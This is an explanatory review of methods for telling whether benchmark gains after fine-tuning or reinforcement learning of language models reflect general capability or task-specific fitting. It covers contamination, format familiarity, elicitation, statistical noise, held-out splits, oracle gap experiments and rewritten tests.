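# Distinguishing general capability gains from task-specific fitting when training language models

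## What a higher score after training can mean

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. After that first stage of training, it is called a base model. It can continue a passage plausibly, but it has had no practice in following instructions or earning rewards. Developers then train it further, on worked answers or on problems that a program can mark, and measure the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The score usually goes up, but what the rise means is harder to establish, because a model can do better on a mathematics test without being any better at mathematics, for instance by putting its final answer where the marking program looks for it. Anyone claiming a general improvement has to address several less impressive explanations first.

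*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty. The researchers trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single mathematics problem, repeated many times. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost exactly the same result. The choice of problem did not matter much, since most of the others tried individually added about 30 points or more.

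One of the best training problems is to find how fast the wind must blow to put a certain pressure on a sail. The base model could already do nearly all of it. It had trouble only with the last step, the cube root of 2048, and even there 57.8% of its attempts ended in 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place (the answer key had 12.8). It is hard to see how training on this problem could have taught a model the algebra, geometry and number theory that MATH500 covers.

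### How the training works

Two training methods recur throughout this field. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trainers show the model problems with good solutions and adjust its weights to make those solutions more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The standard recipe is SFT followed by RL. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as supplying knowledge and output format, and RL as sharpening the model towards strategies that earn more reward.

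Wang and colleagues mostly used a form of RL called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, say eight.
2. A program scores each attempt, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Each attempt gets an "advantage": its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
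4. The training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the advantage of attempt i as Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r), where rᵢ is the attempt's reward. Suppose two of the eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the reward in that round. The full objective also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy.

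So the reward can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes. Wang and colleagues saw this effect in the exceptions to their 30-point pattern, which were problems on which the model could hardly ever earn a reward. SFT has no such limit, since a demonstration can contain steps that the model would never have written. But small shifts add up over hundreds of rounds of RL, so a model late in training may write solutions that were vanishingly rare at the start. The mechanism is a reason to suspect that RL brings out old abilities, but it doesn't prove that RL does only that.

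### Five explanations

A score can rise because the test questions, or close equivalents, were in the training data (contamination) and the model recalls the answers. Fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty reveal this, because a model that relied on recall loses its gain on them. In the experiment with one training problem, the RL stage cannot have leaked the 500 test questions, but the base model could have seen them in pretraining. In that case, RL may have made it better at retrieving them.

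A gain that holds up on new questions may still come from task familiarity, which means knowing how a kind of test is posed and answered. For example, the model may learn to mark its final answer properly or to finish within the length limit. Wang and colleagues report that such format fixing may explain most of the gain from training on some single problems, and a similarly large part of the gain from training on the full set of 1,209. If the same mathematics is posed in another way and the answer is requested in another form, a gain that depended on the old format should shrink. One can also give the untrained model the same practice with the format and see how much of the gap closes.

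Elicitation is a deeper change than learning a format. The model already has the ability but seldom uses it, and training brings it out, perhaps by making step-by-step work a habit. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and kept only a term that encourages varied output, and the MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points. This strongly suggests elicitation, because that training gave no information about which answers were right, so the model can hardly have learned new mathematics from it. Researchers can distinguish elicitation from a new ability by testing the starting model with better prompts or with many attempts per problem (the measure called pass@k). If it can already solve the problems under those conditions, the training has made an existing ability more reliable.

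If the starting model fails even then and the trained model succeeds, the ability is probably new, but it may be narrow. A model can learn to solve one family of puzzles and nothing else. Tests on tasks that differ from the training tasks in content, format and procedure distinguish a narrow ability from a general one, because only a general ability should carry over to them.

Several of these explanations can apply at once. A 30-point rise might come half from familiarity with the format, a third from elicitation and the rest from something new, and a control that removes one part doesn't show how large each of the others is. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for programming tests, ending with "some mixture of all of the above". The explanations also overlap. A prompt with two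 worked examples shows a base model the format and also nudges it into careful reasoning, so equal practice can remove some of the effect of elicitation along with the unfamiliarity with the format.

### How far the test lies from the training data

Most of these checks depend on held-out material, which the trainers kept out of the training data. How much a check shows depends on what was held out. New questions are the smallest step away from the training data, new types of task are a larger step, and new fields are the largest.

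New questions of a familiar kind are the least demanding test of whether a gain is general, yet some training runs fail it. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. An RL recipe called LIMR raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 20.7% to 30.7% on the 2024 questions, but on the 2025 questions the score went from 8.7% to 7.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues found this pattern in several RL-trained models and interpreted it as overfitting. The evidence for that is the lack of a gain on the 2025 questions, not the drop between years, since the 2025 questions were also harder for the model before RL. With scores this low and noisy, however, a small real gain could have gone undetected. By contrast, OpenThinker, which was trained by SFT on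 another model's reasoning, gained about 18 points over its starting model in both years.

The next level of generalization is success on a different task in the same field. For example, a model trained on problems with numerical answers might have to find the mistake in someone else's proof. Success is near transfer if the two tasks share most of their steps, and it is stronger evidence of general capability the less they overlap.

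The largest change is to test the model on a new subject. Wang and colleagues tried their mathematics-trained models on ARC, a set of school science questions. The base model scored 48.0% on the easier part. Training on the single problem raised that score to 55.8%, while training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%, even though both runs scored 73.6% on MATH500. This divergence is reason enough to test outside the trained field. Even so, the rise to 55.8% may not reflect a gain in general capability. A base model that gives untidy answers will gain on any test once it learns to give tidy ones, so a test in a new field that keeps the old answering procedure can't rule out task familiarity.

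### Why correlations between models do not settle the matter

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a higher score on any good benchmark could be taken as a sign of higher general capability. Shibaev and colleagues define "general coding capability" as a latent factor (a hidden quantity inferred from the scores) that explains why results on different programming tasks rise and fall together.

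But the correlation between scores on different tests comes from comparing different models, and a bigger model with more training data does better at nearly everything. Training one model on one test is a different kind of change, and may not raise its other scores. Similarly, reading and arithmetic scores rise together among schoolchildren of all ages because older children do better at both, but that doesn't mean drilling a child in the times tables will improve her reading.

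The latent factors are also unstable. The ADeLe Team, whose method appears below, point out in a 2026 essay that three statistical analyses of language models found one, two and three underlying factors. They attribute the disagreement to changes in which models were analysed and to benchmark collections that cover too little. Such analyses cannot detect an ability that every model in the sample has to the same degree, because it explains none of the variation between models.

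*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines abilities in advance, using 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and above. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. For each scale, the researchers plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 on natural science.

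The exercise is meant to separate ability from performance. Llama averaged 62% on those science questions. Repeating the hardest ones many times would push the average below 40%, but Llama's ability would still be 4.3. The scales also help predict success on single questions. A predictor built on the ratings distinguished successes from failures with a score of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.81 when Zhou and colleagues held out whole tasks, and to 0.75 when they held out whole benchmarks.

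Researchers could study the effects of training by comparing a model's ability profile before and after it. A general gain in logical reasoning should raise success on demanding reasoning questions from any source, while a gain confined to one benchmark's questions would suggest fitting. The study contains no such comparison because its fifteen models were finished releases. The scales are also vulnerable to fitting, since training a model towards one of the source benchmarks will inflate its estimates on the abilities that benchmark is used to measure.

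### Noise and weak baselines

All of this assumes that the rise in score is not just noise. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). On a 30-question AIME set, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. At 50% accuracy, the standard error on that set is about 9 points, so a 95% interval extends roughly 18 points either way. With 500 questions at the same accuracy, the standard error is about 2 points.

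Part of this uncertainty arises because the model picks its words partly at random. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and saw accuracy on AIME 2024 vary by up to 15 points. They recommend at least ten runs on small tests. Averaging over runs reduces the effect of this randomness, but AIME 2024's thirty questions are still a small sample of mathematics, however many times the model answers them.

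Evaluation settings affect scores as much as random seeds do. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved them by up to 8. Switching testing software lowered one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7% but left another's unchanged. Models scored lower without their usual prompt template, especially those with instruction training. Cutting answers short also lowered scores. Many published gains from RL shrank once these factors were controlled. The Open-RS models, which their developers had credited with gains of 10 to 15 points, showed no significant improvement over their starting model. DeepScaleR, another RL-trained model, still improved, from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025.

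Training also adds random variation to scores, because two runs of the same recipe produce different models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between its own RL runs. With that much variation, it takes 16 training seeds to establish a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain, and about 99 for a 2-point gain. Testing one trained model repeatedly cannot replace the additional seeds, because it does not measure the variation between training runs.

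A higher score can also look like a large gain because the baseline it is compared with is too low. Limozin and colleagues found two software bugs behind a series of papers claiming that blends of SFT and RL beat the standard recipe. The worse bug discarded most of each batch's learning signal during SFT and affected only the standard recipe. Fixing both bugs raised the SFT average from 48.3% to 54.0%. The corrected standard recipe averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 53.2% for the best blend. Outside mathematics, one blend stayed ahead, 62.5% to 59.9%.

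The reported gain from training on one problem may be too large because the starting model's score was measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared RL papers from 2025, including this one, and concluded that most had seriously under-reported the starting model's score. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 51.7% on MATH500, while Wang and colleagues reported 36.0%. Measured from the higher score, the gain falls from about 38 points to about 22. The actual gain may be larger than 22 points, because better test settings could raise the trained model's score too. Only testing both models under the same settings would show how much of the gain remains.

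## Held-out questions from the same benchmark

Testing a model on held-out questions from the same benchmark assumes that developers know what their training data contains, which is hard when it runs to terabytes of web text. It also assumes that a model needs more than familiarity with the benchmark to do well on the held-out questions. Recent experiments cast doubt on both assumptions.

### Test questions hidden in the training data

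Developers usually look for leaked test questions by matching strings. The filter for GPT-3, for example, searched for runs of 13 words that a training text shared with a test question. Such a filter misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for these semantic duplicates, which are training items with the same content as a test question in different words. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data is public.

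The search used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers embedded 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and everything from the later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in all. They then measured the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two lists) between each test question and each training text. For each question, they took 100 candidates from each of five datasets, drawn from the most similar 0.1% of texts. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, judged whether solving each candidate would be enough to solve the test question, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs it flagged.

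Every problem in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Of the filters that leading developers have published, the best single one removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All of them together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. The search also found that at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark that the Olmo team reports scores on, appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's RL stage. The team has since fixed the error.

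How worrying the duplicates are depends on what counts as a duplicate. One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the training data is to find the stretch of a list of integers with the largest sum. The same algorithm solves both, once each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1. Similarly, 63.2% of the CodeForces duplicates share an algorithm but have different problem statements. The 75.9% therefore includes questions that didn't leak, but most of these problems still can't test whether a model can devise an algorithm that was absent from its training data.

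Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and the search covered only a sample of the pretraining text. That claim is safe for MBPP, where 40% of the candidates were duplicates, but less safe for CodeForces. CodeForces has 468 problems with up to 500 candidates each, so the 1,150 confirmed pairs are roughly one candidate in 200. A false-positive rate of a fraction of a percent could therefore noticeably raise the number of problems with "at least one" match. The hand-labelled validation set, with 190 pairs for both benchmarks, is too small to rule out a rate that low.

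### Training on duplicates of half a test

Finding duplicates does not show that they raise scores. To measure their effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split a benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen questions), and tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark. A model that only recalls what it saw should improve on the seen half alone. They call it shallow generalization when the model improves on both halves but not on the related benchmark.

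The starting model was the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3, which is not a reasoning model. So a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote step-by-step solutions to the training items, and Olmo 3 learned to imitate them through SFT. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR | none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 (True Detective) |
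| | exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | new stories, same logic | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 (ARC-Challenge) |
| | exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 (HumanEval) |
| | exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The clearest result comes from 250 MuSR murder mysteries, each a long story with two suspects. A program builds every story on a tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity, so the researchers could make a semantic duplicate by generating a new story from the same tree or by altering branches that don't affect the answer. With every kind of duplicate they used, accuracy rose by about 20 points, and it rose equally on both halves, which recall of particular questions can't explain.

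"Contamination" is an odd word for the unseen half, because the training data contained no duplicates of those questions, only 125 other mysteries built to the same plan, with worked solutions. That is an ordinary training split, and one would expect this gain from practice on a stereotyped task, an effect sometimes called training on the test task. The 20-point gain is still a practical problem, because nothing suggests that the model became a better reasoner in general.

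The evidence for that last point is weaker than it looks from the flat True Detective column. True Detective is a set of detective puzzles on which guessing gives about 24%, and Olmo 3 scored 28.3% before training. As Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge, a modest improvement is hard to detect on a test that a model can barely do. Scores also stayed within about a point and a half on six other benchmarks, including BoolQ (reading comprehension) and WinoGrande (common sense), where the model started at 75.7% and 65.3%. A gain would have been easier to detect on those tests, but they require little of the deduction that the mysteries do.

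Much of the MuSR gain may come from the solutions that Opus 4.5 wrote. Opus 4.5 scores 91.6% on the mysteries, and in a shorter run with it as the teacher, Olmo 3 reached between 85.8% and 87.1%, depending on the type of duplicate. With solutions from a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, Olmo 3 reached between 81.3% and 82.5%. In both cases Olmo 3 finished a few points below its teacher, which suggests that it learned the teacher's way of weighing the evidence and that the teacher's ability limited its score. But the weaker teacher still produced a gain of about 16 points, so most of the improvement doesn't require a teacher as strong as Opus 4.5.

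The teacher comparison can't separate the effect of the worked reasoning from the effect of exposure to mysteries of this type. The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on the corpus texts most similar to MuSR, and accuracy hardly changed (68.6% and 65.3% in two versions). They take this as evidence that duplication matters and similarity of topic does not. But no text in the corpus was very similar to MuSR. The highest cosine similarity was around 0.4, a level at which the judge found almost no duplicates for the programming benchmarks. A more informative control would be to train on Opus 4.5's reasoning about other kinds of puzzle, or on the same mysteries with answers but no reasoning.

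The results on MBPP were different. Exact duplicates added 16.6 points on the seen half and only 2.4 on the unseen half, as expected from recall. Semantic duplicates added 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. They also raised HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks, from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP's unseen half. Each score has a standard error of three to four points, so the HumanEval gain is about twice the standard error of the difference, and the gain on the unseen half is about one and a half times. If the HumanEval gain is real, it is near transfer, since both benchmarks test writing small self-contained functions. One possible cause is that the prompt for making semantic duplicates told Opus 4.5 to write a comment above every line of code. A model that learns to explain each step as it programs might do better on any test of this sort, though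 nobody has checked this explanation.

On ZebraLogic, exact duplicates helped on both halves and paraphrases did very little. Accuracy fell to about 28% when the researchers shuffled the clues, swapped the categories (colours for shapes, say) and paraphrased the text all at once. These figures are hard to interpret because the starting model had already trained on about half of the puzzles in its RL stage, so the "unseen" half was not truly unseen. ARC-Challenge also has little in common with logic grids, since it consists of science questions.

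Olmo 3 scored 18% on ZebraLogic after SFT, 28.4% after a stage of training on preferences between pairs of answers, and 32.9% after RL. The leaked puzzles were in the RL data, and Spiesberger and colleagues found none in the preference data. They conclude that the last 4.5 points probably came from the leak and the 10.4 points before it from better logical reasoning. The leak is a plausible explanation for the last gain, but it doesn't follow that the earlier gain came from better reasoning, because a stage without duplicates can still improve how a model formats its answers or bring out an ability it already had.

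### A realistic dose

Training only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in practice. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They reproduced that rate for MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary SFT examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. A second run used exact copies instead, and a clean run used neither. They trained three base models in all three ways. Two were Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included benchmark material, but the comparison with the clean run is still fair because any such exposure affects all the runs alike.

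After ten passes through the data, semantic duplicates had raised accuracy on the unseen mysteries in all three models:

| Base model | Before training | Clean run | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

The Olmo result is the least reliable. With two suspects, guessing gives 50%, so Olmo's clean run ended at chance. It scored 57.4% after five passes, slightly ahead of the run with duplicates, and its later decline accounts for about half of the final difference. The Qwen models give stronger evidence because the difference was significant after both five and ten passes.

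Whether the dose is realistic depends on the benchmark. MBPP consists of common programming exercises, such as reversing the vowels in a word, and thousands of people have posted code for them. MuSR, by contrast, had no duplicates in Olmo 3's later training data or in the pretraining sample. In the experiment, each mystery had only four duplicates, but murder mysteries made up 5% of the whole mixture. The experiment therefore shows what would happen to MuSR if its problems were as common as MBPP's.

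### Reinforcement learning on the test itself

RL never shows a model a worked solution to copy, so it needs a separate test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, ran an experiment that would ordinarily count as cheating. They took a starting model and trained one copy by RL on a benchmark's training questions, as usual. They trained another copy on the test questions, and then scored both copies on the test. The copy with access to the test is the "oracle", and it ought to have a large advantage if held-out questions are any challenge. The Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) expresses that advantage as a share of the oracle's score:

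OPG = (P_test − P_train) / P_test

Here P_test is the test accuracy after training on the test questions, and P_train is the test accuracy after training on the training questions. For the 7-billion-parameter model on HeadQA, a multiple-choice benchmark from Spanish medical exams, these are 75.60% and 75.20%, so the gap is 0.40 / 75.60, or about 0.5%. The gap was close to zero everywhere, as these rows from the study show. All the models are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, and their sizes are in billions of parameters. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH and DeepScaler contain competition problems.

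| Benchmark, model | Before training | RL on training questions | RL on test questions | OPG | SFT on test questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, 3B | 62.20 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00% | 40.00 |
| MATH, 7B | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% | 64.20 |
| GSM8K, 7B | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% | 79.04 |
| DeepScaler, 3B | 33.38 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.77% | 27.03 |
| HeadQA, 3B | 54.96 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49% | 54.96 |
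| HeadQA, 7B | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% | 52.24 |

The result also held with another RL algorithm, with Llama-3-8B, and on three further benchmarks, including medical questions and logic. Chen and colleagues infer that the benchmarks are at fault, because the test questions resemble the training questions so closely that seeing the test questions beforehand gives no benefit. They think a standard split no longer separates real generalization from pattern matching.

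Another possible explanation is that RL memorises very little. The oracle is supposed to mark the upper limit, yet the 7B oracle answered only 74% of the MATH questions it had trained on. A model that had memorised the answers would score near 100%. SFT can produce such scores. In the realistic-dose experiment, ten passes over exact copies brought the two Qwen models to 99.2% and 100% on the seen mysteries. If RL doesn't store answers, the oracle will show no advantage, however different the test questions are from the training questions.

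Other results support this reading. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that adding test questions to a short RL run gave no significant benefit over clean questions, while adding them to SFT inflated scores considerably. The experiment by Wang and colleagues described in the first section, which trained a model on a single problem, also supports it. Accuracy on that problem reached its ceiling within 100 steps, but scores on other problems kept rising long afterwards, and the model's output on the training problem only degenerated into gibberish after about 1,400 steps of 1,024 attempts each. If one problem works nearly as well as 1,209, it should hardly matter whether the problems come from the training split or the test split.

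*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) adds a smaller piece of evidence. The researchers planted random strings in documents that a model consulted during RL, then checked whether the model had become more likely to produce them. Their detector scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The case isn't quite parallel, since RL reinforces what a model writes and this model had only read the strings.

A small gap is also less surprising where RL produced little improvement. On MATH and DeepScaler, the 3B model gained only about 2 points, so an oracle had little improvement to exceed. HeadQA is the better test because the 7B model gained 23 points there. But it began below the 3B model, which is odd for a larger model of the same family, and training on a tenth of the questions was enough to bring it to 72.94%. Both facts suggest that it mostly learned how to answer this kind of exam, which it could learn equally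 well from the test questions or the training questions.

The contrast with SFT, where Chen and colleagues report gaps of up to 36%, is not reliable evidence for either reading. On MATH and GSM8K, SFT on the test questions left both models worse than before any training, presumably because imitating short answers stopped them from working step by step. These "oracle" scores therefore can't serve as an upper limit. On HeadQA, both models' scores after SFT on the test questions, 54.96% and 52.24%, are identical to their scores before training. This is very unlikely to be chance, and the most likely cause is a copying error. The reported HeadQA gaps of 25% and 32% derive from those scores and should be set aside.

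Both readings have much the same consequence for someone judging a claimed RL gain. A model that does well on held-out questions from the same benchmark has probably not memorised the answers, but RL was unlikely to cause memorisation in the first place. The check doesn't rule out task familiarity or elicitation as explanations for the gain. One could decide between the readings by continuing to train the oracle until it answers nearly all the test questions, and seeing whether the gap appears.

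### Harder and more distant questions

Chen and colleagues also argue that average scores hide differences in how well RL-trained models generalize. They had a language model grade mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each level. The five 7B models averaged nearly the same, between 78.6% and 80.1%. But on the hardest questions, the model trained on that level scored 64.0%, while the others scored between 52.0% and 57.0%.

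That comparison mixes two effects, because the 64.0% is a score on questions the model was trained on. On fresh questions of the hardest level, a 7B model trained at that level scored 52.5%, against 50.0% for the starting model, which on its own would suggest that RL had fitted the particular training questions. The 3B model showed the opposite pattern, gaining 3 points on the trained questions and 25 on fresh ones. Both results are weak evidence. The fresh scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies about 40 questions per level and a standard error near 8 points, and the researchers chose which version of each model to report by its score on these same fresh questions.

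The study's claim that training on hard problems transfers to easy ones, but not the reverse, needs the same care. In the paper's example, the 7B model scored 94.5% on the easiest level after training on the hardest, and 52.0% on the hardest after training on the easiest. Before training, it scored 95.5% on the easiest level and 52.0% on the hardest, so the asymmetry was already there. The averages on the fresh questions support the claim better, at least for the 3B model. Training on either of the two easiest levels raised its average from 69.0% to 72.0%, while training on either of the two hardest raised it to 78.5%. The 7B model's average rose from 79.0% to 81.5% at most.

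Difficulty is one way for a test to move away from the training data, and subject matter is another. For this the researchers embedded 44,785 mathematics problems and trained on 2,000 that lay close together. They sorted the rest by distance from that group into five bins, and tested on 80 problems from each. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from the nearest bin to the farthest:

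| Model | Nearest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Farthest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues call the negative values a "performance inversion" and conclude that narrow training can do harm. But with 80 problems, 2.5 points is two problems and 3.75 points is three. A single score at 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 5.6 points. The error is smaller for a before-and-after comparison on the same problems, but still more than a problem or two. The steady decline across the bins in both models is more convincing than any single value, so the benefit of narrow training probably fades with distance. Whether it turns into harm is an open question. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the preprint of the same study (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported a gain of 17.5 points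 in the nearest bin, more than twice the largest figure in the published version.

### Rewritten and newly written tests

Researchers can change a benchmark's questions or write new ones instead of relying on an old held-out split. The best-known early examples used GSM8K. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI created GSM1k by having people write more than a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, a sign that they had partly memorised the old ones, while the leading models of the time lost almost nothing. In the same year, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and varying the names and numbers. Scores tended to fall when only the numbers changed, and fell much further when the question included an irrelevant remark. The models in both studies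 are now long out of date, so the methods are more useful today than the results.

MATH-Perturb, which Huang, Guo and colleagues published in 2025, improved on those designs. It takes 279 of the hardest MATH problems and makes a simple and a hard version of each. The original method still works on the simple version but fails on the hard one, even though the problem looks much the same. A model that has learned to match problems to methods should therefore do well on the simple versions and poorly on the hard ones. Several reasoning models lost more than 10 points on the hard versions, and some of their errors came from applying the old method where it no longer worked. Many of the altered problems are also harder than the originals, which must account for part of the loss.

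Chen and colleagues rewrote problems most drastically, replacing a true rule in each with a false one and telling the model to use it. One problem changes the formula for the number of divisors of an integer. The usual formula adds one to each exponent in the prime factorisation and multiplies the results, while the new one adds the results together. For 12, which is 2² × 3, this changes the answer from 6 to 5, but an RL-trained model still answered 6. Across all the problems, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the 3B model's from 64.2% to 36.0%. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 94% of them clear and solvable, so faulty questions explain only a small part of the fall.

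Chen and colleagues regard this as proof that the models recite knowledge and do not reason, but recitation can't explain how the 7B model followed the false rule correctly in 41% of cases. More importantly for the effects of training, the study gives no counterfactual score for the starting models, so we can't tell whether RL made the models more rigid, less rigid, or neither.

Most tests with rewritten questions have the same limitation. They typically measure how much a finished model's score drops from the old questions to the new ones, and that drop combines the effect of training with any difference in difficulty. Separating the two requires comparing the finished model's gains over the starting model on both sets, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did for LIMR on AIME.

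Even this comparison can't detect when a model has thoroughly learned a single type of question, as the MuSR experiment shows. Olmo 3's score rose from 66% to about 87% on mysteries it had never seen. If someone had written a fresh set of mysteries to the same plan, as Scale AI did for GSM8K, the model would very likely have kept its whole gain. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting a second benchmark from the same field, chosen so that the model scores well above chance on it.

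Spiesberger and colleagues also consider the objection that shallow generalization may not matter. If developers can bring every common task into the training data, a model could be useful everywhere without generalizing far. The researchers accept this as a legitimate aim but ask developers who pursue it to say so, because a benchmark score then no longer measures what it did when test and training data were separate.

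### Problems that nobody had solved

The answer to an open research problem cannot have leaked into a model's training data, because nobody has found it yet. AI systems have solved several such problems since the spring of 2026. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The technology site The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample in three or more dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026) that the counterexample takes very little time to check and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

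Such results rule out several of the alternative explanations for high benchmark scores. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on its format, and no amount of practice with a marking program would produce one. The literature may still contain the necessary techniques, much as Olmo 3's training data contained the algorithms for most CodeForces problems, but mathematicians also usually settle open questions by combining known techniques.

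Solved conjectures are much weaker evidence of breadth than benchmark results. Benchmark results include failures as well as successes, but people usually announce a solved conjecture without saying how many other problems the same system failed to solve. They may also choose problems that suit the system. There is also no starting model to compare with, so a proof can't show which stage of training produced the ability, or whether that training improved the model's work outside mathematics.

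## Giving every model the same practice before the test

Held-out questions of the same kind can't show whether a model has practised the task, and outsiders can rarely find out, because developers publish little about their training data. A group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen has proposed getting round this by giving every model the same practice before comparing them.

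Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean using any knowledge about a test to decide how to train a model. A developer might add exam-style questions and answers to the pretraining text, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. Unlike contamination, this doesn't involve training on the test questions themselves, and they regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training, which helped some runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up.

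Both problems affect recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" for test questions that enter the training data and "benchmaxxing" for training aimed at a benchmark without its test questions. The researchers let four public base models keep writing after they had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, although none of these was in its prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 9.1%. The evidence for benchmaxxing is less direct. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on 89 programming tasks fell from 83.8% to 68.0% after small changes to the requirements or the starting code, but the changed tasks may be harder. Equal practice corrects only for unequal familiarity with a task, and it won't give the other models answers that one model has memorised.

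### Older and newer models on equal terms

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They split the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. From about that time, developers describe practices in their technical reports that could amount to training on the test task. For example, the developers of Qwen 1.5 and Olmo 1.7 included instruction data in pretraining, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 used benchmark scores to choose their mixture of training texts.

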